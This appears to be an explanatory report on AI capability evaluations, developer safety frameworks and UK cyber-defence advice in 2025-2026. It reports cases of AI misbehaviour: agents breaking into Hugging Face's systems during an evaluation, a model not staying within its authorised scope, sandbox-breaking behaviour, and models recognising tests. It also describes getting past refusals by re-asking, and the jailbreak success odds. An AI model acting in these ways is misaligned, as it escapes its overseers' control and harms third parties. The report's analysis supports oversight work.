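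In October 2026, Utah began a pilot with a clearer review rule. Nolla Health's app prescribes eight topical acne treatments, including to people who have never used them. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The next 400 patients' prescriptions are reviewed weekly, after the app has sent them, and from then on a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If doctors found no serious errors for the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be about 3%. That rate would be alarming for blood thinners but may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

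Checking 10% of prescriptions at random is a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 1,000 and issues 5,000. On average, five patients would receive a dangerous prescription, but a reviewer who checks 500 at random would have only a 39% chance of finding one. A regulator can do better by checking a larger share of the riskier cases and by following up patients who report side effects.

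### What a trend can decide

Suppose three successive versions of a diagnostic system have specificities of 70%, 76% and 82%. A hospital could reasonably expect the next version to be better, so it might sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one, collect test cases from its own patients and reserve staff time for the next evaluation. If a system narrowly misses the standard today, the trend can help the hospital decide whether to wait or to pay for more supervision now.

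The trend can't show that the next version is safe to use, because a model that is better on average may still do worse on the one task the hospital needs. Before allowing a model to treat patients, a hospital or regulator needs results from the version the hospital will use, tested with the same instructions, cut-off and supervision.

A worsening trend can justify quicker action. If the share of Doctronic's recommended renewals that doctors question rose from 9% to 12% to 15% over three months, Utah could extend full review without first proving that a patient had been harmed. A false alarm would mean extra work for doctors and some delay for patients.

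A fall from 9% to 6% and then 3% would be harder to interpret. The system might have improved, or the doctors might have become used to approving whatever it recommends. Doctronic could find out by adding made-up requests that contain known problems to the doctors' queue and counting how many of the problems the doctors catch.

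## How developers decide on release when a model may be dangerous

When a general-purpose model may be dangerous, the company that built it usually decides whether to release it, under rules it wrote itself. Developers call these rules frontier safety frameworks. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, explains what the frameworks have in common. A developer first names a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping someone with a basic technical background to make and use a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, some frameworks require specific safeguards, while others require a second assessment of whether the risk is low enough once the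 safeguards are working.

A relative assessment takes the fewest resources. It compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. The new model passes if it is less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that safeguards made safe and will have similar safeguards. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think attackers are held back by lacking. A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack from start to finish. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices and AISI's simulated networks both work roughly this way.

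Relative assessments are least useful for the most capable model, because no more capable model exists to compare it with. Small differences can also add up over a series of these assessments, as they can over repeated updates to a medical device. If each of ten successive models is 5% more capable than the one before, the last is 63% more capable than the one the developer started from.

### From test results to a level

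Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to convert success rates on tests into the capability levels used in frameworks. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. They choose a cut-off success rate beforehand, for example 10%. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below the cut-off.

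A cut-off as low as 10% makes sense for attacks that can fail without consequences, since the attacker can try again. But the choice of cut-off can change the result, as it did in Irregular's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both models are between the Hard and Elite classes at a cut-off of 10%. Raising the cut-off to 20% leaves Astra there but puts Sol below Easy, because Sol solved only 14% of Easy challenges and 17% of Hard ones.

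A model's risk depends on its combination of skill levels. Irregular assumes that an attacker can reach the same goal by several routes, each with its own minimum levels, and that a model is dangerous if it meets all the minimums for any one route. Suppose one route into a company requires level 3 at writing deceptive emails and level 2 at both exploiting software and moving between machines. A model with levels 3, 2 and 2 can complete this route, but one with levels 5, 1 and 1 can't. Their totals are the same, so evaluators who track an average would miss the difference in risk.

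### OpenAI's decisions from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), listed forecasting among its tasks. The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and applies them to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. The Decoder reported that OpenAI bases its approval decisions on two documents, one about what the model can do and one about how well the safeguards work.

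In June 2025, OpenAI announced extra safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and it expected them to cross it. A month later, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI made the same kind of precautionary decision about GPT-5.3 Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026.

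On 7 August, based on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

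OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools, whereas its earlier rule covered only training and evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It did this partly because of the possible crossing and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI might have paused training because of it whatever Astra's test results were.

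On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gave much more direct evidence than before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

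Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI measured these abilities, but the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the examples it published cover very few. OpenAI used its judgement to conclude that Astra could do this sort of work widely. Relying on judgement is probably unavoidable here, because confirming the level by testing would mean attacking dozens of critical systems.

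OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It first gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber functions, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried 20 jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Refusals therefore can't be the only safeguard. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers to detect misuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

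Seven months passed between the first High rating in cybersecurity and the first Critical one. The warning of 7 August came 25 days before the declaration, which is little time to build new protections. OpenAI could act that fast partly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February.

In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This later decision was mainly about how the model tends to behave, which capability tests can't measure, rather than whether it had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers risks from both capabilities and behaviour. It describes containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their behaviour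 before staff use them, and guarding against both misuse and misbehaviour after release.

### Anthropic's rules and its latest findings

Anthropic's policy used to specify when to test a model again. The October 2024 version required a full reassessment once effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated. Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule brought the next assessment forward when compute grew faster. But nobody knew how much a dangerous skill would grow when effective compute rose fourfold, so the rule could not by itself guarantee a particular safety margin.

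Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its main elements are a risk report every three to six months, a published roadmap of planned safety work, and points at which senior executives or the board can block a major advance. Anthropic now assesses models far more often than either timetable requires. It published system cards on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026.

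These cards use two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

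Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model below CB-2, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. A series of such comparisons risks drift, because small differences between successive models can add up.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, by having people work on demanding research scenarios with the model's help. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (27 of 32) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited loosely relevant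 papers or overrated how new an idea was. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, and thezvi agreed.

The low feasibility scores are better evidence for that decision than the estimates of time saved. Those estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the model, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that experts' guesses about AI help can be very wrong. The time estimates are still useful for comparison if the same kind of grader makes them each time.

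#### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether its models have doubled the pace of progress. In September it reported no sustained doubling. It said the same of Mythos 5.2 in November, but this time the finding was contentious.

METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, according to thezvi. thezvi also notes that 32 of 100 repeated fits came out at 2 or higher, so on these numbers a doubling was less likely than not but could not be ruled out. The estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers close in capability to the earlier one.

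Whether that counts as a crossing depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI acted on Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical, and by that standard Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed. If the 32 fits correspond to roughly a 32% chance of a crossing, a precaution is worthwhile when a missed crossing would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution (0.68/0.32). A capability that a developer considers potentially catastrophic would easily meet that condition.

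The day after the release, Anthropic changed the classification. It stated in an updated filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Its policy allows this because the rule applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the specified acceleration. thezvi thinks Anthropic had also met the threshold based on what it had observed. The same system card had reported that Anthropic's capability index now fitted a steeper trend better than a single jump, which is a reason to expect more growth rather than a pause.

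When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew that later models would be close to an earlier threshold for AI research. It prepared for the expected crossing by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes the first of these reports, from February 2026.

#### One model, two versions

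Anthropic handles cyber and biological risk by releasing the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable blocks a request in either field, an older, less capable model answers instead.

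The safeguards also block harmless requests, and Anthropic has been reducing these blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. A lower count can't show this, because it would fall whether the classifier had become better at recognising harmless requests or had started to let dangerous ones through. As with a diagnostic test, wrongly blocked requests and wrongly allowed ones need to be measured separately.

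Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, but Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second cyber tier, which covers fully autonomous operations with new attack methods. OpenAI had given Astra the highest rating on its own scale two months earlier. Each company defines its own levels, so customers can't use the ratings to determine which model is better at cyberattacks.

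| Date | Decision | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI prepares for High in biology | Expected crossing |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Possible crossing, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3 Codex as High in cybersecurity | Possible crossing, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Preliminary tests and expert opinion |
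| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | Measured attacks, extended by judgement |
| November 2026 | Anthropic finds that its AI research threshold is met | Expected crossing |

Most of the precautions in the table concerned a model that the developer had already built. A trend can prompt a developer to start work on safeguards before the model exists, as happened in June 2025, but when OpenAI had to classify Astra, it relied on tests of Astra.

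### What the EU code asks developers to forecast

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to defining risk tiers for their most capable models, describing the safeguards each tier would require, and forecasting when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Developers must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties, and they may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

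OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI. Those practices are still based on its Preparedness Framework.

A probabilistic forecast can guide a decision even if nobody can name a date. Suppose new safeguards take four months to build, and a developer thinks there is a 30% chance of reaching the next tier in that time. If it waits to start building them, there is at least a 30% chance that the model will be ready before the safeguards, and the developer will have to delay the release or accept the risk. A single estimate of "about a year from now" would hide that possibility.

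Developers are well placed to make such forecasts because they know their own training plans and have seen unreleased models. They also have a reason to choose late dates, because doing so postpones expensive work. A regulator could detect this bias by comparing several years of forecasts with what happened. If crossings that a developer rated 20% likely happened half the time, its probabilities would be too low. This comparison needs many forecasts, but each developer has only a few tiers. Outsiders may not be able to make it, since the code calls for publishing at most a summary.

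Even honest forecasts may be inaccurate, as AISI's were for its hardest simulated network. The duty to forecast probably helps more by making a developer start preparing early than by producing accurate dates.

### Criticisms of the frameworks

Developers judge their own products and lose money if they delay a release, so they have an incentive to read ambiguous results as reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, but both groups still work for the same company. Outside testing separates assessment from development further. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

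Outside testers can contradict a developer, but they don't decide on the release. They may also test a different model from the one customers get. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research at Anthropic, but wasn't certain. OpenAI classified Astra as possibly Critical before it had to, and paused work as a result. This is some evidence that developers don't always put self-interest first, but it is a single case and came weeks after an embarrassing break-in.

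Critics also object that the thresholds are vague. After reading the CB-2 results for Mythos 5.2, thezvi asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision, and found no answer in the card. A developer could reply that a precise number would give false confidence, because no score measures everything that makes an expert hard to replace. The developer could also reply that a precise number might tempt staff to train a model to score just below it.

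Both replies have some merit, but a vague threshold makes the trend much less useful. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had said that a saving of 30 working days would trigger a full review, readers could see that one more increase of that size would nearly reach it. Without such a figure, they know that models are getting closer to the threshold but not how close they are. A developer could publish a review trigger that is separate from the threshold and still use judgement to make the final decision.

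Developers have to rely even more on judgement when models reach or approach the maximum score on a test. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench in September, and Mythos 5.2 was close to one by November. OpenAI responded by having experts use Astra to look for unknown flaws in real software, a task with no maximum score. This gives stronger evidence about one model, but the results are harder to compare over time because real software changes and the next group of experts may choose different targets. Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

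thezvi calls the final judgements "a function of vibes" but thinks most of them are good. The worry is about the way they accumulate. Anthropic presents much of its risk argument as the change since the last model, and thezvi fears that each small weakening will be written off in turn. An occasional assessment from scratch, by people who did not work on the previous one, would help to correct for this.

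Finally, a company can loosen a policy it wrote itself. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the tracked risks, a decision that thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch considered the new version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it gives little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

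In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It changed the policy again later that year, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, the two areas where its models were nearing thresholds. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

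Developers have good reasons to revise rules that they wrote before they had seen such models, and some changes make the rules stricter. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework had one sentence on alignment, while the 2025 version covers misaligned models inside the company. A company that pauses alone may also achieve little if its rivals carry on. But if a threshold moves as models approach it, it can't be used to measure progress consistently. When developers change a threshold, they could keep results comparable by reporting them under both the old and new wording for at least one release.

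## How defenders use capability measurements

Organisations that run computer networks can't control when developers release models, but they can use test results to decide what to fix first and how quickly. In Britain, the NCSC turns AISI's measurements into advice for these organisations. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. Peter Haigh responded the same day in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

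### What the NCSC advised

Haigh told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Such an analysis estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each weakness and how much harm would follow. In 2025, a company might have left a weakness in an old server unfixed because exploiting it would have taken a skilled intruder several days. If a model can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, that reasoning no longer holds, even though the server has not changed.

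The small risks that a company has accepted can add up to a large one. Suppose it has left 50 minor weaknesses in place, each with an independent 1% chance of letting in an attacker within a year. The chance that at least one of them lets in an attacker that year is about 40%. If cheap automated attacks raise each risk to 3%, that chance rises to about 78%.

Organisations should also fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to the list of steps in Help Net Security. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw too, so defenders need to install the fix before attackers can build a working attack. Suppose a company installs updates every 30 days and attackers need three days to build an attack. Attackers could then exploit nine out of ten flaws, for an average of 13.5 days each. With daily updates, the company would fix every flaw before an attack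 was ready. But if attackers need only 12 hours, they could still exploit half the flaws despite daily updates, for an average of six hours each.

The most expensive advice concerns old systems that an organisation can no longer scan, patch or monitor properly. Haigh wants organisations to replace them or take them offline if they face the internet, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell suggests that companies that can't safely patch old equipment separate it from the rest of the network, restrict access with firewalls and watch for unusual activity.

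Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent. The advice can stay the same because intruders still get in by familiar routes. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service.

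The test result supports the urgency better than it supports the particular steps, which come from the NCSC's experience of real intrusions. A success rate on a simulated network can't show how many hours a company has to install an update. The range had no security team, so the test can't show how much monitoring would help. Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can beat any hardened organisation.

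### How long defenders have to prepare

The urgency also depends on how soon attackers can run a comparable model without restrictions. AISI treats the delay between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. To measure this delay, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and compared the release dates.

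On these tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at all four difficulty levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI measured a gap of about seven months on its longer simulated attacks, and had measured six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

Adding these delays to a closed model's release date gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent.

| Closed model | Released | 4 months later | 7 months later | 10 months later |
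|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Early January 2027 | Early April 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-June 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

A cautious defender would therefore aim to be ready for an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra by early January 2027, about a month after the NCSC gave its advice. Haigh used a delay of four to six months, which implies that such models would appear between January and March, but he said only that they would probably appear during 2027.

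Suppose the equivalent model is equally likely to appear on any day between 3 January and 3 April. A company that is ready on 1 February runs a 32% risk that the model appears first. If it isn't ready until 1 March, the risk is 63%.

Some work takes longer than the entire warning period. A company that needs six months to replace a legacy system and starts on 1 December would finish in June. To finish by 3 January, it would have had to start in early July 2026, two months before OpenAI released Astra. Companies therefore have to start slow projects based on a forecast, but they can wait for a test result before taking quick steps, such as disconnecting a server.

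The dates in the table could easily be wrong. AISI based its estimate mainly on two recent open-weight models, which it compared with closed models from before the jump in April. Nobody knows whether open-weight developers will repeat that jump as quickly. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter. A developer might decide not to publish the parameters of a very capable model, which would lengthen the delay.

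Attackers may not wait for an open-weight model, since they can try to get around a closed model's safeguards or buy access through illegal resellers. But an open-weight equivalent would probably make misuse cheaper and harder to stop. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

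### The Kimi K3 assessment

Joint tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, provided an early check on how far open-weight models had come. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes the tests. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, published it on 23 July 2026. The tests used ExploitBench, which also records how far a model gets when it doesn't complete a working attack.

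The test uses 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 scored far lower and could not complete the hardest levels, but it outscored GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models.

This is consistent with a delay of four to seven months, because only about three months had passed since the jump in April, but it doesn't confirm the delay. To convert a gap in scores into months, evaluators also need to find an older closed model that Kimi K3 matches. AISI planned to make that comparison on its own tasks once Moonshot AI released the parameters.

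Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, so defenders should not count on refusals to keep novices from using an open-weight model for attacks, even if no one has tampered with it.

### Giving defenders access first

Developers can use the delay before a public release to let defenders work with a model first. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that governments, large technology companies and banks could secure their systems first. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme has a similar purpose for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI requires extra security vetting before it grants wider access to the model.

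Used defensively, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the UK government used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a government trial called Project DROMOS. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

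The number of flaws defenders have fixed shows that they have done useful work, but not how much safer they are. Fixing 1,000 flaws removes half of them if there were 2,000, but only 1% if there were 100,000. Defenders can estimate the total by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all flaws, its 80 are a fifth of the total, which is then about 400. Two teams that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

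Defenders also have to fix what they find. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* reports that in October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected AI to reveal more weaknesses than people could sort through. He called this the most under-appreciated AI threat in cybersecurity. By spring 2026, the NCSC was telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). In October, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

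AI could also take over some of the repair work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three defensive uses of AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Defenders can't adopt such tools as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker loses little, but a hospital's defensive agent could do serious harm by switching off the wrong machine.

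Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warns that autonomous defence might struggle to keep up unless organisations approach it differently. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the agency's framework for rating the risk of each defensive action. Organisations would automate the safest actions first, which often means letting the AI system advise a person rather than change anything itself.

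The NCSC still thinks defenders have a structural advantage, because they own their networks and can monitor and change them. It says they need investment and discipline to use that advantage. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy.

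Early access can reach only some defenders, and the advantage it gives them doesn't last. RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that capabilities like Mythos Preview's will probably spread, and points to similar work at OpenAI and at the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. Small organisations will benefit most if developers give early access to the people who maintain widely used software, because one fix to the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it.

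### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. A developer can detect this kind of misuse because the attackers' requests pass through its systems. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests, so developers' reports probably miss a lot of misuse.

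Other organisations have found misuse. The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Ukrainian authorities identified malware, linked to Russian state hackers, that used a language model to write its attack commands.

Since September 2026, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan an attack, run ordinary hacking tools, read the results and try again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, many of these frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing a company's own defences. The security firm Infrawatch tracked them on 8,105 machines. Legitimate testers use the same tools, so some of those machines may not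 belong to attackers.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise coincided with the appearance of free frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn. The attackers mostly exploited simple weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, and the frameworks gave them speed, persistence and low costs rather than new skills. A defender who prepares only for the arrival of an open-weight Astra would miss this existing threat. Tests that give every model the same simple scaffold could also miss it, because a better scaffold may have mattered more here than a better model.

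The NCSC's guidance of 24 November suggests defences designed for these tools. Organisations can limit how many requests an account may make, and strip error messages of details that an agent could use to plan its next step. They can also plant fake credentials or files that no legitimate user would touch. An agent that tries them sets off an alarm and wastes part of its limited time and attempts.

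#### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions, detected an intrusion attempt and took services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The department had found no evidence that personal data had been compromised, and payments continued. The prime minister's office said there was no sign that anyone had targeted other departments.

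On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools, the methods or the attackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Engadget's report on Zero Energy nevertheless referred to "an AI-powered hack".

"AI-enabled" could mean that a model ran the whole attack or only helped write a deceptive email. Until investigators say which, the attack is evidence that a large department was vulnerable, but weak evidence about what AI can do. It also can't confirm AISI's results, since nobody has said which model the attackers used.

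### Forecasts and incident counts

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. In May 2025, its *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* forecast that by 2027 AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days. In the full assessment, the NCSC also considered it highly likely that AI tools would enable more groups to break into networks.

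The attacks observed so far fit the forecast about existing methods. None of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The spread of free frameworks fits the forecast about wider access. Neither observation shows how much AI has increased the volume of attacks.

Incident counts are not yet enough to test the forecast of more damaging attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2025 that the NCSC had counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents (its top three categories) in the year to August 2025. ITPro gives a figure of 80 for the following year. A drop that large would be evidence against the forecast only if the NCSC used the same categories in both years, and neither article establishes that it did.

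Even if the categories matched, the incident counts would be hard to interpret. The latest year ended on 31 August 2026, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the totals don't separate those attacks from others. The NCSC received 1,831 reports that year, up from 1,727, but the number depends on how willing victims are to report. The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours. That would give analysts better data, but it would also raise the count even if attacks did not increase.

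In November 2026, the NCSC made a forecast that will be easier to check. It said attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90%. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, but "real prospect" is too vague to score afterwards.

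### Could publication help attackers?

Publishing capability measurements probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided that evaluators leave out working attack methods and any flaws that software makers have not yet fixed. A capable attacker can find out what a model can do by trying it, but a small company can't build a simulated network to learn what it faces. Publication still carries some risk. Criminals can learn from AISI's report on Zero Energy which models solved the range, how long they took and what each run cost, and this might persuade some of them that an attack is affordable.

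Evaluators could instead brief governments and large companies privately. AISI's findings reached the prime minister before publication, and the NCSC had already helped to review the range. Private briefings don't reach the thousands of smaller organisations that also have to update their systems, though, and delay has a cost. AISI published its results 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models are only four months behind, almost three-quarters of the preparation time had passed. (OpenAI had itself announced in September that the model had reached its highest cyber risk level, so defenders did have some earlier warning.)

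### Do repeated warnings still work?

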